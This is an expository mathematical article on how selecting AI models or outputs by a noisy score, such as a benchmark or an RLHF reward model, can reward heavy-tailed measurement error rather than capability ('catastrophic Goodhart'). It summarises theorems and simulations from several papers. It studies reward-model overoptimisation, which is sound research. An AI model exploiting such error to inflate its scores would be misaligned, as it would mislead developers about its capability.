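# Power-law distributions in AI capability and evaluation error: heavy tails and selection by score

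## Scores, errors and the tails of distributions

A developer trains 1,000 versions of a language model, has the budget to run each one through a single test, and releases the version with the highest score. Every test has some error, so that version may have come first because it is the most capable or because its score overstated its capability by more than the other scores did, and usually both contribute.

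Selecting by score favors both capability and measurement error. This happens when a program writes a hundred answers and keeps the one that an automatic grader rates highest, or when a training algorithm keeps adjusting a model towards whatever earns good ratings. Whether selection favors capability or error more depends a good deal on how often each takes extreme values. Power laws, a family of distributions in which the probability of a value falls only slowly as the value grows, are the standard case for studying this.

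Write V for a candidate's true capability, meaning whatever the developer actually wants more of, and U for its score. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

This equation assumes nothing by itself, because X is whatever part of the score V doesn't account for. X includes luck in which questions came up, mistakes in the answer key, test questions that leaked into the training data, and a grader's bias toward long or confident answers. The assumptions concern how V and X vary across candidates. The usual one is that they are independent, so knowing a candidate's capability gives no information about its error. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it is often false.

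Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from 1975, was about statistical regularities that break down when people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the law using the same additive model in different notation, starting with the correlation between score and capability. If the error is independent of capability and ε is the ratio of its standard deviation to that of capability, the correlation equals 1/√(1 + ε²). An error about half as spread out as capability (ε = 0.48) therefore gives a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider high enough for a good test.

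That formula uses only the two variances. Two tests can both correlate at 0.9 with real capability across all candidates and still behave very differently among the top few, because how often the largest errors occur depends on the tails of the error distribution, not just its variance.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) for large x. It always shrinks as x grows, and the rate at which it shrinks is its important property.

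A distribution is light-tailed if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, e^(−tx) with t above zero. The normal distribution falls much faster than that, roughly like e^(−x²/2) when x counts standard deviations. The exponential distribution is the boundary case and counts as light. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write this as the condition that e^(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t, however small. (Some writers keep the term for distributions with infinite variance, which is a narrower class.)

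A power law is a heavy tail in which, for large x, P(X > x) is close to C x^(−a), where C is a constant and a is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a. If a = 3, the probability is divided by eight whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Wierman notes in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* that the Pareto distribution, which is a pure power law above some minimum value, is the only distribution with exactly this property. With an exponential tail, doubling x instead squares a probability that was already small.

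A smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when a is 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite when a is 1 or below. Statisticians estimate a from the largest observations, with tools such as the Hill estimator. Many papers instead quote the exponent of the density, which is a + 1, so a density that falls like x^(−4) has tail exponent 3.

The log-normal distribution is the other heavy-tailed distribution that matters here. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normal. Its tail falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law, and its mean and variance are always finite. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent effects with finite variance is close to normal. Multiplying many independent positive factors adds their logarithms, so the product tends to be close to log-normal.

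Two errors with mean zero and the same standard deviation can have different tails. Suppose one is normal and the other follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are power laws with a = 3. The table gives the chance that a single draw from each lands above a given level.

| Level, in standard deviations | Normal error | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
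|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 |

A normal error is more likely than a heavy-tailed one to exceed two standard deviations. Someone who checked a test against careful human judgement on 50 models would struggle to tell which kind of error it had. The heavy-tailed error is more than 5,000 times as likely as the normal one to exceed five standard deviations.

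Strictly, real scores cannot be heavy-tailed, because they are bounded. A benchmark marked out of 100, for example, cannot be wrong by more than 100 points. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so any score that a grading model assigns to them also has a maximum. They therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. This definition seems sensible, because selection only reaches a finite distance into the tail, and the shape matters up to that point.

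### One large term or many moderate ones

A score is a sum, so it matters how large sums usually arise. In a thought experiment by Wierman, a lecturer asks 50 students for their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000. The first total probably means that many of the students are a little over six feet tall. The second probably means that one student is a celebrity with around a million followers, not that each student has about 20,000. Wierman calls the first pattern a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe.

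An example with two terms shows why. Suppose two independent normal variables with standard deviation 1 add up to 10. The density of each is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so their joint density is proportional to e^(−25) for a split of 5 and 5, and to e^(−50) for a split of 10 and 0. The even split is about 70 billion times more likely. Because the exponent depends on the square of each value, two moderate values are nearly always a more likely way to reach the total than a single large one.

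Now let the two variables be positive, with densities proportional to (1 + x)^(−4), a power law with a = 3. The even split has a relative density of 6^(−8), about 1 in 1.7 million, and the lopsided split has one of 11^(−4), about 1 in 15,000. The lopsided split is therefore over a hundred times more likely, and this ratio grows with the total. For two exponential variables, every split of 10 has the same density, e^(−10), which is one good reason to draw the line between light and heavy tails at the exponential.

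A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows. The limit is 2 because either draw can be the large one, and cases where both are fairly large contribute almost nothing. This is the standard form of what probabilists call the principle of a single big jump. With more terms, the probability of a large sum stays comparable to the probability of a large maximum. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) gives this as the reason these distributions are popular in models of insurance and ruin, where a single claim can bankrupt a company.

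Power laws, log-normals and the other heavy-tailed distributions in common use are all subexponential, although the subexponential class is slightly narrower than the heavy-tailed class. (A separate literature in statistics uses "subexponential" for tails that fall at least exponentially fast, which is nearly the opposite.) *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that a single term can also dominate large sums outside the heavy-tailed class, so a dominant term suggests heavy tails but does not prove them.

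A score U is the sum of capability V and error X. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes what makes up a very high score. If V and X are both normal, the top score combines a good deal of each, in proportions that depend on the two variances. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the top score is due almost entirely to one of them, and each is equally likely. The averages can be the same in both cases, but with heavy tails a developer who picks the top scorer gets either an outstanding model or an ordinary one with an outstanding error. If the error has the heavier tail, an extreme score will usually be due mostly to error. Working out how much of the gain in capability remains in that case requires theorems with further conditions.

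### How the largest of N draws grows

The more candidates there are, the further into the tail selection reaches. A simple estimate of the largest of N independent draws is the level m that one draw in N exceeds, which satisfies N × P(X > m) = 1.

For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the equation is N e^(−m) = 1, so m = ln N. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the tail is roughly e^(−m²/2), so m ≈ √(2 ln N). For a power law, N m^(−a) = 1 gives m = N^(1/a), up to a constant. The first two grow very slowly with N. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds 0.69 to the largest value under the exponential, but multiplies it by 2^(1/a) under a power law, which is 1.26 for a = 3.

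These formulas give rates of growth and are slightly inaccurate as values. For example, √(2 ln N) is too high for the normal distribution. The next table gives the exact medians for three distributions with equal variance, again in standard deviations.

| Number of draws | Normal | Symmetric exponential | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 14.5 |
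| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 67 |

*Theory of Financial Risk* also gives the figure of 6.3 for 10,000 exponential draws, as an example of how slowly a logarithm grows. That figure is correct in standard deviations; in the raw units of the formula, the median is 8.9. Increasing the number of candidates from a hundred to a million roughly doubles the largest normal error but multiplies the largest Student t error by more than twenty. With a hundred candidates, the largest Student t and exponential errors are still about equal, so a developer who selects from only a few candidates may never notice which kind of error the test has.

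A general result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, underlies these rates. *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, follows one of three limiting laws. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet law, unbounded tails that fall faster than any power lead to the Gumbel law, and distributions with a hard upper limit lead to the Weibull law. In the Weibull case, which strictly speaking includes test scores in per cent, the gap between the maximum and the upper limit shrinks like a negative power of N.

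The log-normal is heavy-tailed, but it belongs to the Gumbel class, along with the normal and the exponential. The maximum of N draws from it grows like e^(σ√(2 ln N)), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. This is faster than any power of ln N but eventually slower than N^(1/a) for every positive a. A heavy-tailed distribution therefore need not follow a power law, and the difference can matter a lot when selecting from a very large number of candidates.

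### Power-law distributions and scaling laws

People who work on AI mostly encounter power laws as neural scaling laws. A neural scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's loss, its prediction error on held-out text, falls as developers use more computation for training. A typical form is L = L₀ + k C^(−b), where C is the amount of computation, L₀ is a floor, and k and b are fitted constants. This power-law relation predicts the loss for a given C, whereas a power-law distribution describes how often values of different sizes occur. The formula doesn't show how many models have a large C or how much models with the same C differ from each other.

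A test's error can shrink as a power law in the number of questions without having a power-law tail. Suppose a test consists of n independent questions, and its only error is luck in which questions came up. The standard deviation of that error in the average score falls like n^(−1/2), an exact power law. But by the central limit theorem the error itself is close to normally distributed, and the normal distribution has about the lightest tail used in practice.

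A scaling law determines the distribution of capability only if we also know how computation is distributed across models. If capability equals k C^b, with b positive, and computation has a power-law tail with exponent a, then capability has a power-law tail with exponent a/b. If computation is log-normal, so is capability. If every developer uses about the same amount of computation, the formula produces hardly any spread in capability. Loss cannot go below L₀, so the best models bunch up just above that floor, and capability measured by how far the loss has fallen has an upper limit. A scaling law is therefore compatible with any kind of tail in V, and an argument for a power law in capability needs data on the population of models.

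### Three models of selection

Most of the theory uses one of three idealised descriptions of how a developer selects.

With a score threshold, the developer keeps every candidate that scores above some level t and examines how their average V changes as t rises. With best-of-N, the developer draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means harder selection. With a KL penalty, a training algorithm changes the model to raise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

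The KL divergence of a new distribution P from an old one Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of ln(P/Q), measured in nats. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more weight on outputs that were rare under Q. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average of U minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained against those predictions. Kwa and colleagues describe the main purpose of the penalty as keeping the trained model's outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its errors are hopefully small.

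A threshold can also be compared with a penalty by measuring both in nats. Keeping only the top 1% of outputs multiplies the probability of each output kept by 100, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

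## What an extreme score shows when error is independent of capability

If error is independent of capability, and capability is bounded or light-tailed, the tail of the error distribution determines how much a very high score reveals about capability. This may not hold if capability follows a power law. Three different outcomes are possible, and a pool with only two kinds of candidate can show all three.

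### A pool with 10% good candidates

Suppose 10% of candidates are good and have V = 1, while the rest have V = 0. Errors are independent of V, with mean zero and variance 1. Now take a candidate with score s. Its error was s − 1 if it is good and s if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule

odds that it is good = (0.1 / 0.9) × f(s − 1) / f(s),

where f is the probability density of the error. The factor 0.1/0.9 is the odds before anyone looks at the score. Everything the score adds is in the ratio f(s − 1) / f(s), which measures how much more common an error of s − 1 is than an error of s.

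With normal error, f(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the ratio is e^(s − 1/2). That is about 4.5 at a score of 2, 33 at a score of 4 and 1,800 at a score of 8.

The Laplace distribution is the symmetric exponential. With variance 1, its density is proportional to e^(−√2|x|), so the ratio stays at e^√2, or about 4.1, for every score of 1 or more.

A Student t error with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, has a density proportional to (1 + x²)^(−2). The ratio of the density at s − 1 to the density at s is then [(1 + s²) / (1 + (s − 1)²)]², which is 6.25 at a score of 2, 2.89 at 4 and 1.69 at 8. As s grows, the ratio approaches 1, the value at which the score provides no evidence about capability.

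Dividing each ratio by nine gives the odds, and the odds give these probabilities that the candidate is good.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| 4 | 79% | 31% | 24% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 31% | 16% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 31% | 10.4% |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed error looks like the best of the three. Its curve turns where the derivative of (1 + s²) / (1 + (s − 1)²) is zero, which reduces to s² − s − 1 = 0. The positive solution, s ≈ 1.6, is the peak, where the candidate has a 43% chance of being good. Above that score, the chance falls as the score rises.

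The normal column is encouraging, but the scores in its lower rows would almost never occur if errors were normal. Only about one candidate in 8 trillion would score above 8, compared with one in 2,300 under Student t error. A developer who sees a score that high should therefore start to doubt that the errors are normal.

When a developer keeps every candidate above a threshold, the share of good candidates among those kept is an average over all the scores above it. With Student t error, this share peaks at 39% at a threshold of about 1.25, which keeps the top 9% of the pool. The share falls to 20% at a threshold of 4 and to 14% at a threshold of 8.

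### The slope of the log density

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this calculation into a general theorem. They look at the slope of minus the log density of the error,

ψ(t) = −d/dt ln f(t),

which measures how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In the example, the logarithm of f(s − 1) / f(s) is the integral of ψ from s − 1 to s. So the log-odds that a candidate is good equal the log-odds before the score plus the average slope over the last unit of error.

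In the example, the normal error has ψ(t) = t, which grows without bound. The Laplace error has ψ(t) = √2 at every positive t. The Student t error has ψ(t) = 4t / (1 + t²), which rises to 2 at t = 1 and then falls toward zero. With the Student t error, the odds stop improving once ψ(s) is no larger than ψ(s − 1), which happens at s ≈ 1.6.

The theorem covers any bounded V, with two values or a continuous range. It requires an error that is independent of V and has a positive, reasonably smooth density, and it requires ψ(t) to approach some limit λ, which may be zero or infinite. As the score grows, the expected capability of a candidate with that score then approaches

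m(λ) = E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

This is an average of V in which a candidate with capability v has weight e^(λv). If λ is infinite, all the weight goes to the most capable candidates, and expected capability approaches the maximum. This happens with normal error and with any error whose density is like e^(−|t|^b) for b above 1. If λ is positive and finite, as for Laplace and logistic errors, expected capability levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. In the example λ = √2, so good candidates have 4.1 times the weight of the others, which gives the 31%. If λ is zero, every candidate has equal weight, and expected capability returns to the average of the whole pool. This happens with Student t and Pareto errors, and also with log-normal error, which isn't a power law.

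The reasoning behind the theorem compares ways of dividing a score s between capability and error. If a candidate has one more unit of capability, its score needs one unit less of error, which is about e^ψ(s) times more likely. Under normal error, that factor grows without limit as s increases, so eventually only the most capable candidates could plausibly have produced the score. Under a power law, the factor shrinks to 1. An error of 1,000 is nearly as likely as an error of 999, so the score is little evidence that the candidate has the extra unit of capability.

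Gui and colleagues also show that a higher score never lowers expected capability, whatever the distribution of V, exactly when the log density of the error is concave, meaning that ψ never decreases. The normal and Laplace distributions meet this condition, but no Student t distribution does, even one with 30 degrees of freedom, which most people would struggle to tell from a normal.

More worryingly, even if only a small random fraction of errors comes from a power law and the rest from a light-tailed distribution, λ is zero and, by the theorem, expected capability returns to the average as the score grows. Suppose 99% of errors in the pool above are normal and 1% are Student t. The chance that a candidate is good is 33% at a score of 2 and 76% at a score of 4, close to the purely normal figures. It peaks at about 78% near a score of 4.3, then drops to 21% at 6 and 16% at 8, as if every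 error were Student t. Only about one candidate in 12,000 scores beyond the peak, so someone who tested a few thousand would probably only see the chance rise with the score.

Bayesian statisticians knew the core of this decades ago. Philip Dawid, in *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973), studied when an observation loses its influence on an estimate as it moves further from what the prior predicts. Anthony O'Hagan, in *On outlier rejection phenomena in Bayes inference* (1979), asked which error distributions allow this. The behavior is useful in their setting because an analysis that assumes heavy-tailed errors automatically ignores an extreme reading. A developer who selects the top scorer is in a worse position, because they are deliberately choosing an extreme reading.

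The idea reached writers on AI through two forum essays. *Why the tails come apart*, by the pseudonymous Thrasymachus, describes a mild version of the effect, in which the candidates with the best scores are very good but not the very best. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes that essay's examples as roughly normally distributed and cites Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* for a harsher version. In Neyman's version, a little selection raises expected capability, but further selection increasingly favors error until the gain disappears.

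### How many candidates it takes

A limit as the score goes to infinity may not matter in practice, so Gui and colleagues simulated 162 settings to see how soon the three outcomes appear. They combined three distributions of capability (uniform, two-valued with equal odds, and normal), six correlations between score and capability from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error. Eight kinds of error were independent of capability: normal, Laplace, and Student t with six different degrees of freedom. The ninth scaled with capability, which broke the independence assumption.

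For each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and computed the average true capability of the highest-scoring of N candidates, for N up to 512. They recorded a downturn only when the 95% confidence interval for the drop in this average from its peak to N = 512 lay entirely above zero.

The 54 settings with uniform capability are the cleanest test, and 24 of them had a downturn. These 24 were all the settings with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, at all six correlations. With normal error, capability rose all the way to N = 512. With Laplace error, it levelled off and never clearly fell. Results were mixed with 10 degrees of freedom. With 30, capability rose throughout, even though the theorem guarantees an eventual fall.

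The reason is that the gain over a random pick shrinks faster when the error has a heavier tail. For an error with tail exponent a (the degrees of freedom, for a Student t), the gain eventually shrinks like N^(−1/a). At N = 512, that factor is 0.08 for a = 2.5 and 0.81 for a = 30.

A better test delays the downturn and makes it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and shrank the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of capability. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the drop was only 0.02 standard deviations, which would matter to few developers.

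The other two distributions of capability gave less consistent results. Two-valued capability produced 28 downturns, 19 plateaus and 7 steady rises. Normally distributed capability, which the theorem doesn't cover because it is unbounded, produced 17 downturns, 6 plateaus and 31 steady rises.

The simulation drew its independent errors from the distributions that the theorem describes, so the agreement is mostly a check on the algebra, not evidence that real tests have such errors. The simulation does show that the best number of candidates, N, can be uncomfortably small. In a separate calculation for a pool in which half the candidates are good, the best N was 5, 11 and about 23 for Student t errors with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the error barely changed these numbers. Picking the best of 100 answers would be well past the peak in each case.

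### Capability without an upper limit

Normally distributed capability has a light tail but no maximum, so it cannot approach one. Kwa and colleagues cover this case with two theorems about a score threshold t. Both assume that capability V and error X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

The optimistic one, their Theorem 6, has two further conditions. V must have no upper bound, and the tail of the error must satisfy

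P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

The average capability of the candidates above the threshold then grows without limit. Nothing in the theorem restricts the tail of V.

The proof is short. Pick any level c, and compare candidates with V below c to candidates with V above c + 1. To pass the threshold, someone in the lower group needs an error above t − c, whereas an error above t − c − 1 is enough for anyone in the upper group. Among those who pass, the ratio of the lower group to the upper group is therefore at most

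[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] × [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The left-hand factor goes to zero by assumption and the right-hand factor is fixed, so the lower group's share of those who pass goes to zero. The lower group also can't pull the average down as its share shrinks, because its members who pass are, on average, at least as capable as the group as a whole. Since c can be any number, the average capability of those who pass has no upper limit.

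The error must meet a stricter condition than being light-tailed. Normal error meets it, but Laplace error doesn't, because for large t its tail probability falls by the same factor with each unit increase in t. If V is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error is Laplace with variance 1, the same weighting by e^(λV) as before makes average capability level off at √2, about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, even though capability has no upper limit.

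The pessimistic result is Theorem 5, which gives conditions for catastrophic Goodhart. Besides independence and a finite mean for V, it requires that

- X is subexponential (the single-big-jump property);
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p above 1.

Then the average of V among candidates above the threshold returns to the average of V in the whole pool. The last condition always holds if V is bounded or light-tailed, so it matters only when capability is heavy-tailed.

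To prove the theorem, Kwa and colleagues choose a function h(t) that grows to infinity so slowly that P(X > t − h(t)) is almost the same as P(X > t). They then split the possible values of V into four regions and bound what each adds to the average.

| Region of V | Why it cannot move the average |
|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | V is rarely this low, and passing from here takes an even larger error than usual. |
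| Between −h(t) and h(t) | The error has nearly the same chance of clearing the remaining gap at every V in this range, so passing hardly changes the distribution of V. |
| Between h(t) and t − h(t) | A candidate here needs both a fairly large V and a fairly large X, which is rare for subexponential errors. |
| Above t − h(t) | V does nearly all the work by itself, which is much rarer than an error doing it. |

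As t grows, the region between −h(t) and h(t) comes to hold almost everyone who passes, and the average V there approaches that of the pool. Candidates in the upper two regions can have a V of t or more, so even a few of them could still raise the overall average unless their share shrinks faster than 1/t. This is why p has to be above 1.

Independence also guarantees that the candidates who pass have, on average, at least the average capability of the pool, whatever the two distributions and the threshold, because a more capable candidate is always at least as likely to pass. Catastrophic Goodhart under independence therefore wastes the effort of selecting but doesn't lower average capability. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets the guarantee as an exercise. It may not hold if error depends on capability.

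Kwa and colleagues also ran a small simulation, with 100 trials for each setting and up to 65,536 candidates. When capability was normally distributed, they gave it twice the standard deviation of the error, so most of the variation in scores came from capability. With normal error, the top scorer's capability kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With log-normal error, and with Student t error with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, it rose at first and began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. With error from a Lévy distribution, a power law with a tail exponent of 1/2 and an infinite mean, selection never noticeably raised capability.

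### Correlation among the selected

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same model to ask whether score and capability are still correlated among the top fraction α of candidates by score. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to zero and a strong one if it becomes negative.

The simplest case is a capability spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an exponential error of mean 1/λ. Once the threshold is above 1, capability and score have exactly zero correlation among those who pass, and raising the threshold further doesn't change their average capability. That average is about 1 − 1/λ when errors are small. Its exact value is the m(λ) of the 2026 theorem, so the two papers agree. If the average error is 0.1, the top 10% of candidates have an average capability of 0.90, and so do the top 1% and the top 0.01%.

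When capability and error are both normal, with ε again the ratio of their standard deviations, the correlation among the top fraction α is roughly 1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α))) for very small α. It goes to zero as α shrinks, but extremely slowly. They judge selection to be essentially safe while α is above e^(−1/(2ε²)), which is 12% for an overall correlation of 0.9 and about 2 in 100 billion for 0.99.

I don't think a developer should treat the 12% as a stopping point, though, because selecting by score can still work when the correlation among the top scorers is close to zero. When capability and error are both normally distributed, expected capability rises linearly with the score. At an overall correlation of 0.9, each extra point of score adds 0.81 points of expected capability, however high the score already is. The correlation is lower within the top group because its members have nearly the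 same score, so differences in score explain little of the variation in their capability.

The correlation turns negative when error follows a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for capability spread evenly between 0 and 1 and error with a tail exponent above 2. As selection gets stricter, average capability among those selected rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to 1/2. The correlation among them drops below zero and then gradually returns to zero. Its lowest value is about −1/2, which occurs when the tail exponent is near 3, errors are small, and the selected fraction is comparable to ε.

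A negative correlation may seem odd when more capability can only add to a score. It comes from the way power laws overshoot. If an error follows a power law and is known to exceed x, its expected value is x × a/(a − 1), so the expected excess is proportional to x. A candidate with capability v needs an error of at least t − v to pass a threshold t. Given that it passes, its expected score is

t + (t − v) / (a − 1).

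When error follows a power law, the expected score of a candidate who passes the threshold decreases as capability V increases. With a = 3 and a threshold of 10, a candidate who passes has an expected score of 14.5 if V = 1 and 15 if V = 0. The weaker candidate needs a larger error to pass, and the expected overshoot grows with the error required. With exponential error, the expected overshoot is the same for every candidate, so the correlation between capability and score among those who pass is zero. With normal error, the expected overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, and the correlation stays positive.

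El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from these results. When errors are thick-tailed, a developer should not select a smaller fraction than ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and capability. A correlation of 0.9 gives about 48% (they print 49%), so the developer should select at least about the top half. A correlation of 0.99 gives 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which almost no real test could reach.

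The rule seems too strict to use as it stands, because it takes only the correlation as input and leaves out the tail of the error. At a correlation of 0.95, it forbids keeping less than the top 33%. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues at that correlation, the winner's capability peaked at the best of 32 even for the heaviest tail they tried, and the best of 32 is typically in the top 3%. The pool with 10% good candidates is a more extreme case. Its correlation is only 0.29, which puts ε above 3 and rules out any selection at all, yet keeping the top 9% nearly quadruples the share of good candidates under Student t error.

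El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of log-normal error. Their numerical results, again for evenly spread capability, suggested a "double descent", in which average capability rose with harder selection, fell, and then rose to a higher level than before. They warned that the computation might be unreliable and that the pattern might not hold for smaller errors.

The second rise in that computation can't be the limiting behavior. The log-normal slope ψ goes to zero, so expected capability returns to 1/2 by the 2026 theorem. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives the same limit, since log-normal errors are subexponential and a bounded capability meets the other conditions. A temporary second rise is harder to exclude, but the log-normal ψ rises to a single peak and then falls, so expected capability at a given score can change direction only within a band of scores one unit wide, the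 width of the range of V. A numerical error seems a more likely explanation.

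## When capability itself follows a power law

If capability also follows a power law, a very high score usually comes from either very high capability or a very large error, and the two tail exponents determine which is more common. The exponents also determine the average capability of high scorers, but in a different way, so that average can keep rising with the score even when most high scores come from error.

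Suppose that for large x

P(V > x) ≈ A x^(−a) and P(X > x) ≈ B x^(−b),

with V and X independent and both exponents above 1, so that both averages are finite. The constants A and B reflect the typical size of capability and of error. Call a candidate a winner if its score exceeds the threshold t.

### How many winners are exceptional

Power-law tails have the single-big-jump property, so for large t nearly every winner passed because either its capability or its error was about as large as t by itself. The chance of winning is therefore close to A t^(−a) + B t^(−b), and the share of winners with exceptional capability is

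s = A t^(−a) / (A t^(−a) + B t^(−b)) = 1 / (1 + (B/A) t^(a−b)).

If a is below b, capability has the heavier tail and s approaches 1 as the threshold rises. If a is above b, s approaches 0. If the exponents are equal, s stays at A/(A + B) however high the threshold is, so the size of the errors matters even at very high thresholds. For example, with a = b = 3 and A = B, half the winners are exceptional. Halving the errors would divide B by eight and raise that share to 8/9.

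### How capable the average winner is

The average capability of the exceptional winners is roughly t × a/(a − 1), the average of a power law above t. The other winners passed because of their errors, so their average capability is close to the average of the whole pool, μ. Combining the two groups gives

E[V | U > t] ≈ (1 − s) μ + s × t × a/(a − 1).

When the error has the heavier tail, s is close to (A/B) t^(−(a−b)) for large t, so the second term is a constant times t^(1+b−a). As the threshold rises, exceptional winners become rarer, but their capability grows in proportion to t. If a − b is less than 1, the increase in capability outweighs the growing rarity, and the average rises without limit.

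If a = 2.5 and b = 2, and both distributions are pure Pareto with a minimum of 1, then A = B = 1. At a threshold of 100, s = 1/(1 + √100) = 1/11, or about 9%. The average capability in the pool is 2.5/1.5 = 1.67. Ten in every eleven winners also average about 1.67, and the rest average about 167, so the overall average among winners is 16.7, ten times the pool average. These formulas leave out smaller terms, but numerical integration gives 16.6, so they are accurate enough here.

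The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps between the exponents. With A = B = 1, the results depend only on a − b and t. The table gives average capability as a multiple of the pool average.

| a − b | Exceptional share, t = 100 | Average capability, t = 100 | Exceptional share, t = 10,000 | Average capability, t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 91% | 91 | 99% | 9,900 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 5,000 |
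| 0.5 | 9% | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.0 | 0.01% | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.0001% | 1.01 |

Whether the row for 0.5 counts as success depends on how the developer uses the winners. A developer who deploys many winners and benefits from their total capability does very well, but one who picks a single winner gets an ordinary candidate ten times out of eleven. At t = 100, the median winner has a capability of about 1.4, compared with 1.3 for the whole pool, so selection typically does barely better than a random pick.

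The error also makes selection much less effective. In this example, about one candidate in 8,800 scores above 100. If the developer could measure capability perfectly and kept the same fraction, the average capability of those selected would be 63 instead of 16.6.

### Why catastrophic Goodhart needs a gap above one

When a − b is above 1, the term t^(1+b−a) shrinks to zero as t grows, and the average capability of the winners returns to μ, which is called catastrophic Goodhart. When a − b is exactly 1, the term is constant and the average levels off above μ, at twice the pool average in the table.

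The theorem by Kwa and colleagues has the same boundary. For two power laws, the expression t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) in its tail condition behaves like t^(p+b−a). This goes to zero for some p above 1 exactly when a − b is above 1. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the condition as capability having a lighter tail "by more than a linear factor". *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up, gives the detailed proof; its authors had not seen the result elsewhere in the literature.

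The same argument works if we swap capability and error. If a = 2 and b = 2.5, 91% of winners at t = 100 are exceptional, but the winners' average error is still about ten times the pool's average, and it grows with the threshold. The developer has mostly picked the right candidates but will still overestimate them on average. As the threshold rises, the winners' average error approaches the pool's average only if b exceeds a by more than 1.

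The band in which flukes dominate but the average still improves is a feature of power laws. If capability and error are both log-normal, and the logarithm of the error has the larger standard deviation, the ratio of capability's tail to the error's falls faster than any power of t. The condition for catastrophic Goodhart then holds however small the difference in standard deviations is. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a heavy-tailed example in which giving capability half the scale of the error is enough to lose the whole gain in the limit. If both follow power laws with equal exponents, halving the scale of capability only changes A, and the average still grows in proportion to t.

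### How far selection has to go

These limits depend on the exponents, but how soon they matter depends a great deal on the size of the errors. When the error has the heavier tail, flukes and exceptional winners are equally common at

t = (A/B)^(1/(a−b)).

In the example with a = 2.5 and b = 2, this threshold is about 1, so flukes outnumber exceptional winners at every high threshold. If every error were ten times smaller, B would be divided by 100. The two groups would then be equal at a threshold of 10,000, which only about one candidate in 5 billion would reach. At t = 100, the share of exceptional winners would rise from 9% to 91%. A developer using this test would not notice that the error had the heavier tail, even after testing millions of candidates.

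El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar delay in a numerical example with a = 6 and b = 2.5. The gap of 3.5 is far into the catastrophic range, but the harmful effect appeared only when selection kept about one candidate in 4 million. Conversely, if errors are typically large but have a slightly lighter tail than capability, most winners may be flukes at every threshold reachable in practice.

### Correlation among the winners

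El-Mhamdi and Hoang also worked out the correlation among the winners when capability and error both follow power laws (their Theorem 5, which is different from Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5). They write γ and β for the exponents of the densities of capability and error, so γ = a + 1 and β = b + 1. Both exponents must be above 3, because the correlation is defined only if both variances are finite.

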